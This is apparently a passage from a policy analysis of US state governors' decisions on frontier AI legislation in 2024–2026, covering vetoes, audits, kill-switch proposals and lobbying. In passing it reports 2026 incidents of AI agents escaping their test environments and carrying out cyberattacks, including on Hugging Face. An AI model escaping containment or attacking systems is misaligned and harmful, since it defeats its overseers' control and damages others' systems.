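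The argument for letting officials act before a hearing is that an AI agent attacking a power grid could do its damage in minutes. But a mistaken order could cut off businesses and hospitals that rely on the model before a judge had looked at the evidence. A shutdown also cannot easily reach copies that other people already run on their own servers, as the report acknowledges, according to Al Bayan. It would therefore work better against OpenAI's closed models than against a model whose weights anyone can download.

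The most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP. California's report proposes requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and letting the state cap this work once it creates a material risk of catastrophe. It recommends against imposing a cap immediately.

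*Newsom*, a campaign page by AI Special Session, quotes that recommendation and disagrees with it, arguing that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. If the state waited, officials would have to recognize a material risk and act on it faster than the companies' automated research advanced. But a state that set a cap now would do so without the figures the disclosure rule is meant to supply. The proposal would give the state a power to hold in reserve, though some supporters have described it as a ban on recursive self-improvement.

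*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) does not list liability for catastrophic harm among its proposals. Wiener had left it out of SB 53 after the veto, and Newsom did not ask to restore it. In the week of the report, however, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks its agents carried out. The case may show how much responsibility developers have under existing law.

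### No session to pass it in

Newsom could not enact any of these proposals himself. In a September interview with Politico, he had raised the idea of a special session of the legislature, which would meet outside the normal calendar and could pass laws that take effect sooner than ordinary bills. The legislature had finished its regular work on 31 August, before most of September's alarm, and its two-year term ended on 30 November.

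In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session*, the lobbyist Chris Micheli said that every pending bill had expired with the old legislature. The new one was to meet for about two hours on 7 December to organize, then adjourn until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Newsom could call a session for December, but Micheli thought the Assembly and Senate were unlikely to convene it.

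Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club in late November that he was ready to call a session if legislative leaders were willing. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* quotes him as saying the new administration would "land that plane" but would take five or six months longer. He thought California would be better off acting within 30 days.

Newsom caused some of the delay himself. His order of 18 September gave the agencies until 16 November to report, which left two weeks, including Thanksgiving, before the old legislature's term ended. He could have called legislators back in September to vote on audits and a shutdown requirement, since SB 1047 already contained draft language for both. But they would have had to pass a technical law quickly during an election campaign, and nobody had yet done the work needed for the licensing system and the cap on automated research.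 Waiting for the experts was sensible if he wanted a good bill, but it made him much less likely to be the governor who signed it.

On 1 December, at a Politico event in San Francisco, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that the order would let agencies start the administrative work for laws he thought could pass within a few months. He said four legislators, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and McNerney has one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

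An order of this kind can save time by letting agencies work out how they would license a verifier before a law takes effect. But agencies cannot enforce a bill that has not passed, and California currently has no power to shut down a model in the way the report proposes.

Becerra will therefore decide how fast the plan moves. He called it "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Companies would have to earn trust "through verification, not pinky promises", he said in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). His list did not include a cap on AI that builds AI. He may support one, but he has not publicly committed to it. Micheli expects legislators to defer somewhat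 to the new governor on whether to hurry.

The plan will also have to pass without Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. In November voters elected him to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress, and he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 on his own, with a letter of objections. To pass a similar bill, he needed majorities in both houses, legislative leaders willing to call their members back, and more than six weeks left in office. The two-thirds requirement for overrides had made his veto powerful, but it did not help him pass a bill he wanted.

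### Hochul's moratorium

Hochul had more room to act alone because her main AI decision of the year was about data centers. In May, as legislators began pushing for a moratorium on them, she said the state was not talking about "a full-out moratorium". She suggested helping communities benefit from the projects instead, the reporter Jon Campbell recalled in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*. On 14 July she imposed a moratorium by executive order, pausing new projects for up to a year while officials write guidelines to protect residents and the environment. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* described it as the first in the country to cover a whole state.

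Hochul's order applies to the largest data centers. Legislators had already passed a stricter moratorium that also covers smaller ones. According to Campbell, technology companies were "kind of okay" with Hochul's version but hated the legislature's. She promoted her order aggressively in the last months of her re-election campaign, when polls showed that voters in New York and elsewhere were deeply skeptical of data centers. By late November she had not signed or vetoed the legislature's bill, and she has until the end of the year to do so.

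Hochul's executive order gives her more leverage over the data center moratorium bill. She can now veto the bill and still have a moratorium that she designed, whereas a veto without the order would have left New York with none, and she would have had to explain why. In Tsebelis's terms, she has moved the status quo close to her own ideal, so few of the laws that legislators want would be improvements for her. This advantage will shrink as the year-long pause runs out. She could also sign the bill and use a chapter amendment to remove the smaller data centers from it, much as she signed the RAISE Act and replaced its contents.

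### Registration, warnings and toys

Hochul's work on frontier models in 2026 was mostly carrying out the RAISE Act. The state opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, The Paypers reported. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will implement the law. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would use its enforcement powers against a company that failed to register.

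Hochul also launched a center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. She had announced it in January with $55 million in donations and capital. It could supply some of the outside scrutiny that the RAISE Act lacks. But because the act does not require audits, the center may have to rely on the companies' cooperation or test only what any customer can use.

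In November Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required every generative AI platform to display a clear notice that its output might be inaccurate. The legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously. Its sponsors, Assembly Member Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, had a personal reason for writing it, because in 2024 Meta's AI had generated false sexual harassment allegations against them and several other state legislators.

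Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill on constitutional grounds, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Hochul. In her veto statement, she called the bill "inflexible" and said it would apply to AI systems "regardless of context", including artistic works that nobody expects to be factual. She thought this might violate free speech protections.

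Her objection has merit, since a warning that a fictional story may be inaccurate would be silly and a court might find it unconstitutional. It also resembles Newsom's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which people used a model. But Hochul could have asked for an exemption for fiction and art in a chapter amendment. Vanel said he had tried, with the industry's help, to make the wording flexible, and he hoped to reach a compromise with her the next year. There is no account of why they did not reach one in 2026.

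The bill would have required little change from OpenAI, because ChatGPT already shows such a warning. xAI put Grok's warning in the terms of service, where few users would see it. The trade groups may have worried more about a precedent for compulsory notices than about this particular notice. Their legal argument was close to Hochul's stated reason, so lobbying may have influenced her, but her lawyers could easily have reached the same view on their own.

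At about the same time, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots, similar to one California had already adopted. In October she had signed a law restricting chatbots that deceive minors or manipulate them emotionally, which takes effect in June 2027. Campbell connected the toy ban to the way Hochul presents herself as New York's first "mom governor", and thought Hochul was trying to become known as an AI skeptic after several years of being more of an AI champion. When reporters asked Hochul about AI regulation after she signed the toy ban, she pointed to her State of the State address in January.

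### Did the incidents change their minds?

The escaped agents help explain Newsom's decisions much better than Hochul's. His AI orders in March and May were about procurement and jobs, and he turned to catastrophic risk in September. His proposals for a kill switch, an expanded reporting duty and outside evaluators inside the labs also match the incidents closely. A governor who only wanted to look active on AI could have chosen less specific measures.

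The incidents cannot explain Hochul's moratorium. She announced it on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and a pause in construction does nothing about agents that escape from a test. She also did not issue an order like Newsom's in the months that followed, although the RAISE Act's duty to report incidents is as narrow as California's was and she had the same reason to revisit it. She may do so in January, but her record so far suggests that new evidence alone does not make a governor reopen a law she has recently negotiated.

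Hugging Face disclosed the attack while the legislature still had weeks left in its session, and Newsom issued his order two months later. In the meantime, the researcher resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. Those events drew attention to the risk but added little evidence about it, so public alarm probably affected the timing of the order, even if the hacks affected its content.

### Voters who had started to care

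Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 despite public support for AI regulation. By 2026, voters cared enough about AI for politicians to campaign on it. Axios reported that politicians in both parties were using hostility to data centers against their opponents, including Republican candidates for governor in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

In May, shortly before he signed his order on jobs, Newsom talked about resentment of AI driving future elections, according to the Miami Herald. His interest in AI as a political issue came before the hacks, so they cannot have caused it.

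Public opinion best explains Hochul's moratorium. She reversed her position within about two months, a few months before an election, on an issue that voters could see in their own towns and on their electricity bills. The accuracy-warning bill had almost unanimous support in the legislature but was not prominent in her campaign, and she vetoed it after the election. The timing of the veto is weak evidence that she was willing to regulate AI only until the election, because New York governors usually leave contentious bills until the end of the year, even in years without an election, and the toy ban also came after the election.

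The stricter moratorium on Hochul's desk will be a better test of her motives. If she vetoes it or weakens it to match her own order, that would be consistent with wanting the popularity of a moratorium without a serious conflict with technology companies. If she signs it as written, a few months after resisting the idea and with no election coming, votes and lobbying will both look like weaker explanations for her decisions.

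### What the companies were asking for

Newsom used the companies' change of position as an argument, saying in September that AI chief executives were "begging for regulation". In 2024 most of the industry had told him that SB 1047 would damage California's economy. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the auditing bills he signed. Axios observed that his position on a kill switch matched work the labs were already doing. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the November report. He had helped lead Newsom's first group of AI experts after the veto.

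Amodei went further in a 30 November post, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and he called for legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. On recursive self-improvement, a leading developer was asking for at least as much as Newsom's report had recommended.

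As a result, Newsom described the economic stake differently, although the industry was as important to California as before. His September order has the same figure as his 2024 veto message, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the figure in a May release was 33 (Governor of California, 2026). In 2024 he had worried about a chilling effect, but now he wrote that growth and safety rules were "fully compatible". California's dependence on AI companies had made him listen to them in 2024, and in 2026 he could listen to them and reach the opposite conclusion.

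Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed it, while OpenAI supported a narrower version. Newsom's report also proposes testing models, as well as checking whether a company has followed its own plan. If OpenAI opposes that part of McNerney's new bill, Becerra, as governor, will have to choose between two of California's leading AI companies. Newsom did not face that choice in September because both companies supported the bills he signed.

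Hochul's decisions are also consistent with what companies would accept, since the companies tolerated her moratorium and opposed the bill she vetoed. Her three most visible measures of the year, on data centers, toys and children's chatbots, imposed no new safety duties on frontier model developers.

### 2028, and a bill for someone else to pass

Newsom was widely expected to run for president, and other likely candidates were already talking about AI. The week he issued his September order, Kamala Harris called for slowing down advanced AI and Pritzker promoted the Illinois law. Axios wrote that Newsom "wasn't going to sit this one out". He released the November report in Washington, where he attacked President Trump for leaving regulation to the companies and urged Congress to adopt California's framework.

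In 2024, Newsom's political ambitions gave him reasons both to sign and to veto. By 2026, they gave him a clearer reason to support stricter rules. Potential rivals for the Democratic nomination supported such rules, Trump opposed them, and several of the best-known technology executives were asking for regulation. Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress had made his 2024 veto easier to defend, but a Democrat who argued against AI regulation in September 2026 would have risked sounding like Trump.

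The hacks also made it easier for Newsom to guess how people would judge him in five or ten years, which Thad Kousser had said in 2024 was a concern of his. Advocates appealed to that concern when the report came out. Jay Shooster of the group Citizen Safe AI said Newsom could become "one of the most important people in history" if he got the recommendations into law.

Newsom could also propose strict rules with little political risk. Someone else will have to find the votes and money for them, and take the blame if an emergency shutdown turns out to be a mistake. Even his deadlines for carrying out the two auditing laws fall after he leaves office. Meanwhile, he can tell Democratic primary voters that he proposed a kill switch for AI. His proposals are therefore weaker evidence of what he would accept than signing a bill would be.

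Newsom's efforts to get the plan passed before January count in his favor. He said publicly that delay would be harmful, arranged for agencies to prepare, and told reporters there was "no time to waste". But he risked little by asking for a session that legislative leaders were unlikely to hold. Calling legislators back in September, with ten weeks left in their term, would have been riskier, because they might have sent him a bill with mandatory audits and he would have had to sign it or explain a second veto.

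## Comparing the cases: where the bills lost provisions, and why

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are "very similar" in scope and substance, apart from the audits in Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). None of them makes a developer liable for a catastrophe, requires it to be able to shut down its models, or forbids it from releasing a dangerous one. SB 1047 contained all three rules when it reached Newsom in 2024, and the RAISE Act still banned unsafe releases when it reached Hochul in 2025.

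### Where each provision went

The table shows the stage at which each bill lost a provision. "Anticipated" means the sponsor seems to have left the provision out because he expected the governor to refuse it.

| Provision | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Governor: vetoed | Legislature: added in July, gone by early September | Legislature: dropped in June | Kept |
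| Liability for a catastrophe | Legislature lowered the standard of care; governor vetoed the rest | Anticipated | Legislature narrowed it; governor removed the rest | Not in the bill that passed |
| Shutdown capability | Governor: vetoed | Anticipated, probably | Not in the bill that passed | Not in the bill that passed |
| Limits on release | Governor: vetoed | Anticipated, probably | Governor: removed in December | Not in the bill that passed |
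| Incident deadline | Governor: 72 hours, vetoed | 15 days; stage unclear | Kept at 72 hours | Kept at 72 hours |
| Reporting stolen weights before anyone is hurt | Governor: vetoed | Legislature: removed in late summer | Governor: removed in December | Not in the bill that passed |
| Penalties | Legislature cut most of those that applied before harm; governor vetoed the rest | Legislature: cut from $10 million to $1 million | Governor: cut by 90% | $1 million, then $3 million, as in New York |

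A veto removes every provision in a bill, so the SB 1047 column is a poor guide to which ones Newsom disliked. His veto message did not mention audits or shutdown, and two years later he proposed both.

The legislature had also changed SB 1047's audit requirement before the bill reached Newsom. Under the June 2024 version, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a model commercially, starting in 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would instead have required a yearly audit from 2026, but developers would no longer have needed an auditor's approval to release a model.

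The final text of SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, so a careful developer would have had a defense. If a careless one caused a disaster, the attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, as well as penalties. The law firm Fisher Phillips misdescribed the bill as imposing "strict liability", which would have made a developer pay for a disaster however careful it had been.

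Under SB 1047, a court could have fined a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the least expensive kind the bill covered apart from modified versions of other models, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. New York's legislators put the same dollar amounts in the RAISE Act, but SB 1047's maximums would have risen with the cost of training, to $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion model. The enacted laws have fixed maximums of $1 million or $3 million.

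SB 1047 also defined a safety incident more broadly than the later laws do. A developer would have had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That wording would probably have covered at least some of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their testing environments. After those incidents, Newsom asked his agencies for a wider reporting duty.

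### Which stage decided the outcome

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was decisive in the sense that changing this stage alone would have given California a frontier AI law in 2024. The bill would have become law even if he had neither signed nor vetoed it.

The legislature's failure to override him also meets the same test, at least on paper. CalMatters' *SB 1047* still lists the bill's last action as "Consideration of Governor's veto pending" because the Senate never took up the veto. But the bill had fallen short of two thirds in the Assembly, so an override was very unlikely.

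The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 had much less effect than the fight over them suggests. According to the Los Angeles Times, some people thought at the time that they helped the bill pass the Assembly. But no version of the bill became law, so the concessions did not spare any company a legal duty that year. They mattered later, when Wiener wrote a bill close to what Anthropic had asked for.

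SB 53 omitted liability for catastrophes because of the governor's known position. Wiener would probably have included it if he had expected the governor to accept it. The same reasoning applies to shutdown provisions and limits on release, though the evidence is thinner.

It is harder to tell whether the governor or the legislature was responsible for removing the audits. After they were removed, the Assembly sent the bill back to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which had added them in July, according to a floor transcript published by CalMatters. Committee members could have objected, although the session had only days left, but the audits stayed out. If Newsom would have signed a bill with audits, the legislature was responsible for removing them, but nobody outside his office knows whether he would have.

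Hochul clearly decided that New York would drop the ban on unsafe releases and set much lower fines. Legislators had passed the ban and the higher fines by large majorities, but both were lost in talks that began with her draft. The sponsors won back their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so she did not decide that provision.

New York's legislature removed audits from its bill in June. In December, Hochul's draft replaced the whole bill with California's text, which had no audits. If legislators had kept the audits in June, they would probably have lost them in December, unless the sponsors had bargained for audits in place of something else. Either stage was probably enough on its own to remove the audits, so neither passes the test.

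In Illinois, the legislature decided to require audits. A veto by Pritzker might not have changed that, because it would have stood only if at least 17 of the 52 senators or 40 of the 110 House members who voted for SB 315 had declined to override it.

These outcomes are not independent. Hochul copied SB 53, and Illinois legislators borrowed from both earlier laws, so a provision that Wiener left out because of Newsom was missing from the text that the other two states started with. Researchers who compare societies call this Galton's problem. If three neighbors have the same custom because two copied the third, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The three laws therefore provide fewer than three separate tests of how much governors matter, but the copying also meant that Newsom's 2024 veto affected what developers have to do under all three.

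### Lobbying the governor

A governor's decision and industry lobbying can both help explain why a bill lost a provision. The stage at which a provision disappeared identifies the official who removed it, but not the official's reasons. Hochul removed the ban on unsafe releases after technology companies had asked her to follow California, and their request may have influenced her decision.

Companies approach governors before the legislature has finished with a bill. In Virginia, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Governor Glenn Youngkin on 19 February 2025, asking him to veto HB 2094, a bill on AI and discrimination. The state Senate passed the bill that day, and the House gave its final approval the next day.

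A company that expects the governor to veto a bill also has less reason to fight it in the legislature. Google lobbied lightly against SB 1047 in the Capitol, by Wiener's account, and legislators passed the bill comfortably. Companies might have spent far more on lobbying legislators if the governor had been certain to sign, so the vote doesn't show that the industry would have lost in the legislature anyway. The possibility of a veto can therefore make legislators look more independent of lobbyists than they are.

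The comparison rules out the simplest account of lobbying, in which companies defeated strict rules by winning over legislators. That account fits the cuts to SB 1047's enforcement provisions and perhaps the loss of audits in SB 53, but not the veto of SB 1047 or most of what happened to the RAISE Act.

### Votes that cost nothing, and overrides nobody tried

A legislator who expects a veto can vote for a strict bill and take credit for it without ever facing the consequences. If many did so, the governors' decisions would be less important than they appear, since some of the bills would have failed under a governor who was sure to sign.

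New York offers some support for this suspicion. Both houses passed the strict RAISE Act overwhelmingly in June 2025, then replaced it with a much milder law the following winter. Members who cared strongly about the ban on unsafe releases could have voted against the replacement. But rejecting it would have broken the agreement with Hochul, and legislators rely on such agreements for dozens of bills a year. Accepting the change therefore does not prove the first vote was insincere.

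The suspicion fits SB 1047 less well. Wiener spent the summer weakening the bill to win over a leading company and nervous colleagues. A sponsor who wanted only the credit for a doomed bill could have left it strict. Some of the Assembly Democrats who did not vote may also have thought that taking a side would hurt them politically.

A governor's veto stands only if the legislature doesn't override it. The RAISE Act's sponsors had won more than the two thirds of both houses needed for an override, but they still negotiated as though Hochul could kill the bill. Part of the governor's apparent power therefore comes from the legislature's choice not to override.

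Virginia's legislature considered an override but lacked the votes. HB 2094 had passed the Senate 21 to 19 and the House 52 to 46, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094*. With the same 98 House members voting, a two-thirds majority would have required 66 votes. Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March, the last day he could act, and the House let the veto stand on 2 April.

### Bills that never reached a governor

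SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all passed both houses. Studying only bills like these makes governors look more decisive than they are, because almost no one else can stop a bill once it has passed. Suppose legislators introduce 100 AI bills, committees and floor votes stop 90, and governors veto 2 of the remaining 10. Someone who looks only at those 10 will attribute every failure to governors, although governors caused only 2 of the 92 failures.

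By May 2025, legislators in 45 states and Puerto Rico had filed at least 550 pieces of AI legislation that year, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in CT Mirror (2025). Illinois senators alone held hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills in April 2026, but the evidence about Pritzker comes from one law.

Utah's HB 286, a frontier AI bill, failed before the governor could act on it. The bill, sponsored by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, called for developers to write and publish safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, according to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). It would also have protected whistleblowers. A House committee supported it unanimously, PYMNTS reported.

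On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs called the bill "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that does not say which provisions the administration disliked. The memo went to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Days later, the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill (set it aside), and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the subject.

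HB 286 stopped in the legislature, although legislators had good reason to think Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, was open to it. At an event in Washington on 19 February, he objected to the administration's interference and said states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). He did not have to decide whether to sign the bill, so his remarks carried less political risk than a signature would have.

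Connecticut's SB 2 also died in the legislature, but because of the governor. It was broader than a frontier AI bill and dealt mainly with AI that businesses use to make decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. The state Senate passed it 24 to 12 in April 2024. House Speaker Matt Ritter could have spared Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, from threatening a veto in public by quietly declining to call a vote. But Ritter wanted the administration to commit itself first, and told Connecticut Public (2024), "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill.'"

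Lamont then told reporters that he would veto the bill, and the House let it die on 8 May, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) by CBIA, the state's main business lobby. Exactly two thirds of the Senate's 36 members had voted for the bill, enough for an override if the House had matched that share.

The sponsor, Senator James Maroney, tried again in 2025. On the night of the Senate vote, he removed the rules on algorithmic discrimination and exempted health care. The bill passed 32 to 4, with support from seven of the chamber's 11 Republicans. Lamont still worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations". CT Mirror reported that the House did not take up the bill after he again threatened a veto. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) also attributes the bill's failure to the veto threat.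 Legislators did pass a ban on sexual deepfakes that year.

A list of vetoes would not include Connecticut's SB 2 in either year, and a table like the one above would mark it as lost in the legislature. Leaving out bills that died early, as Utah's did, exaggerates how often governors are the obstacle. But it also understates their influence by hiding bills like SB 2, which legislators abandoned because the governor opposed them. Nobody has counted how many of the hundreds of failed AI bills belong to each group.

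Lamont's later action was fairly consistent with his stated reason. In 2024 he had said that "you shouldn't have one state doing it" and that governors should act together (Fortune, 2024). On 2 June 2026, after California and New York had enacted their laws, he announced that he had signed an AI bill (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026). But the bill was also mild for frontier developers. It protects their whistleblowers without requiring safety frameworks or transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

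### The four pressures, case by case

The second table sets career ambition, donors, the state's economic stake and national politicians against the main choices of Newsom, Hochul and Pritzker.

| Choice | Ambition | Donors | Economic stake | National politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (2024) | Fits, but so would signing | Possible; the best-known gift was three years old | Fits; he gave this reason | Fits; Pelosi and eight other House Democrats opposed the bill |
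| Newsom signs SB 53 (2025) | Fits, but so might a veto | Fits the mild text, not the signature | Fits the mild text, not the change of decision | Little direct pressure; the Senate had just rejected preemption |
| Hochul rewrites the RAISE Act (2025) | Fits a compromise | Fits; fundraisers overlapped with her rewrite | Little evidence | Trump's order came after her offer and may have helped the sponsors |
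| Pritzker signs SB 315 (2026) | Fits | Fits, but OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill | Fits; Illinois has few developers | Trump's opposition made signing more attractive |
| Newsom proposes audits and a shutdown power (2026) | Fits | No clear evidence | Does not explain the change | Trump's opposition made acting more attractive |
| Hochul pauses new data centers (2026) | Fits; an election was near | No clear evidence | Does not fit | No clear evidence |
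| Hochul vetoes accuracy warnings (2026) | Weak; the election was over | Trade groups lobbied her, but the role of donations is unclear | Little evidence | No clear evidence |

Governors' ambition can explain their choices in nearly every row, but mostly because it could also have explained the opposite choices. We can't test this explanation unless we know in advance whether a governor cares more about pleasing donors or voters.

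A narrower version, about re-election, can be tested. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, compared US governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those barred by term limits. Under Democratic governors, taxes and spending changed when a term limit applied, which suggests that the prospect of re-election affects what governors do. But Newsom could not run again in 2024, 2025 or 2026, so re-election cannot explain why he decided differently in those years. It better explains Hochul's reversal on data centers, which came a few months before an election.

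Research gives little support to the idea that political contributions buy decisions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect.

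Donations seem to be better at buying access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its members. The members were all donors, but the group told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

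Governors may behave differently from members of Congress, partly because one governor's decision can matter more to a donor than one vote among hundreds. The access finding still matches what is known about these cases. Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyist and Ron Conway could get Newsom's or Hochul's attention, and so could Alex Bores after he raised $250,000 for Hochul. Only in the case of the RAISE Act did recent fundraising coincide with a change the donors' side wanted, and even there Hochul had no earlier promise to break. The donor explanation fits some of the cases but isn't proven in any of them.

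The economic explanation does better, especially for Newsom's veto and the light duties in SB 53. Outside the main cases, it gets some support from Youngkin's message in the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), which is almost entirely about growth. He wrote that HB 2094 would harm job creation and put an "especially onerous burden" on startups without large legal departments. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored small models, so the two governors objected to opposite features of their bills, but both feared driving away business.

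Levi and Ridgway (2025), in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions*, suggested that Youngkin's veto might reflect a growing partisan divide, with state Republicans adopting Trump's position. That may be true of Youngkin, but Newsom and Lamont, both Democrats, made similar economic arguments. Industry disliked the Virginia bill, but the privacy group EPIC also opposed it, arguing in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that it had so many loopholes that it would hardly have protected anyone.

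Virginia and Connecticut also expose a weakness in the economic explanation. If governors were protecting an existing industry, their objections should be strongest in California and weak in Connecticut, which has no comparable industry. Governor Lamont objected anyway. Virginia has an unusual number of data centers, and the law firm Reed Smith called it the "data center capital of the world", but HB 2094 regulated the companies that build and use high-risk AI systems, not data centers. A governor can also worry about failing to attract companies, but counting that motive would give nearly every state a stake, and the explanation could then fit an objection almost anywhere.

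Concern for the state economy also fails to explain what the governors did in 2026. Newsom called for mandatory audits and a shutdown power even though California's AI industry was as important as before, and Hochul's pause on data centers held up investment that a governor worried about growth would want.

The effect of pressure from national politicians has depended on who applied it. Democrats in California's congressional delegation made it politically easier for Newsom to veto. Trump's opposition seems to have made signing easier for Pritzker and a strict plan more attractive to Newsom. In Utah, Republican legislative leaders did what the White House wanted, while Governor Cox, also a Republican, complained about the interference. Politicians' requests probably work best on people who need the goodwill of the politicians' party, but Cox's response shows that this is only a tendency.

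Governors also tended to favor safeguards they controlled. In his veto message, Youngkin cited his own executive order on AI, and in his 2024 message, Newsom cited risk studies he had ordered. Late changes to SB 53 moved duties from California's elected attorney general to agencies under the governor, and Hochul agreed to a new office inside a state department. Illinois is the exception. Pritzker signed SB 315 without asking for a change, although, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

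The position of the leading developers matches the governors' choices on frontier AI better than any of the four pressures. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it and Anthropic offered only cautious approval. A year later, he signed a bill that Anthropic endorsed. Hochul replaced the RAISE Act with a text that large developers were already preparing to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's audit law by the time Pritzker signed it. Both companies also supported the two auditing bills that Newsom signed in September 2026. None of these governors signed a frontier AI law while both companies opposed it.

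However, the companies may have been following the governors. A developer that expects a bill to become law gains little by opposing it to the end and may win goodwill by endorsing it. OpenAI's late endorsement of California's auditing bills fits that account. No governor who had already promised strict rules has yet had to decide on a bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic opposed. Such a case would distinguish between the two explanations.
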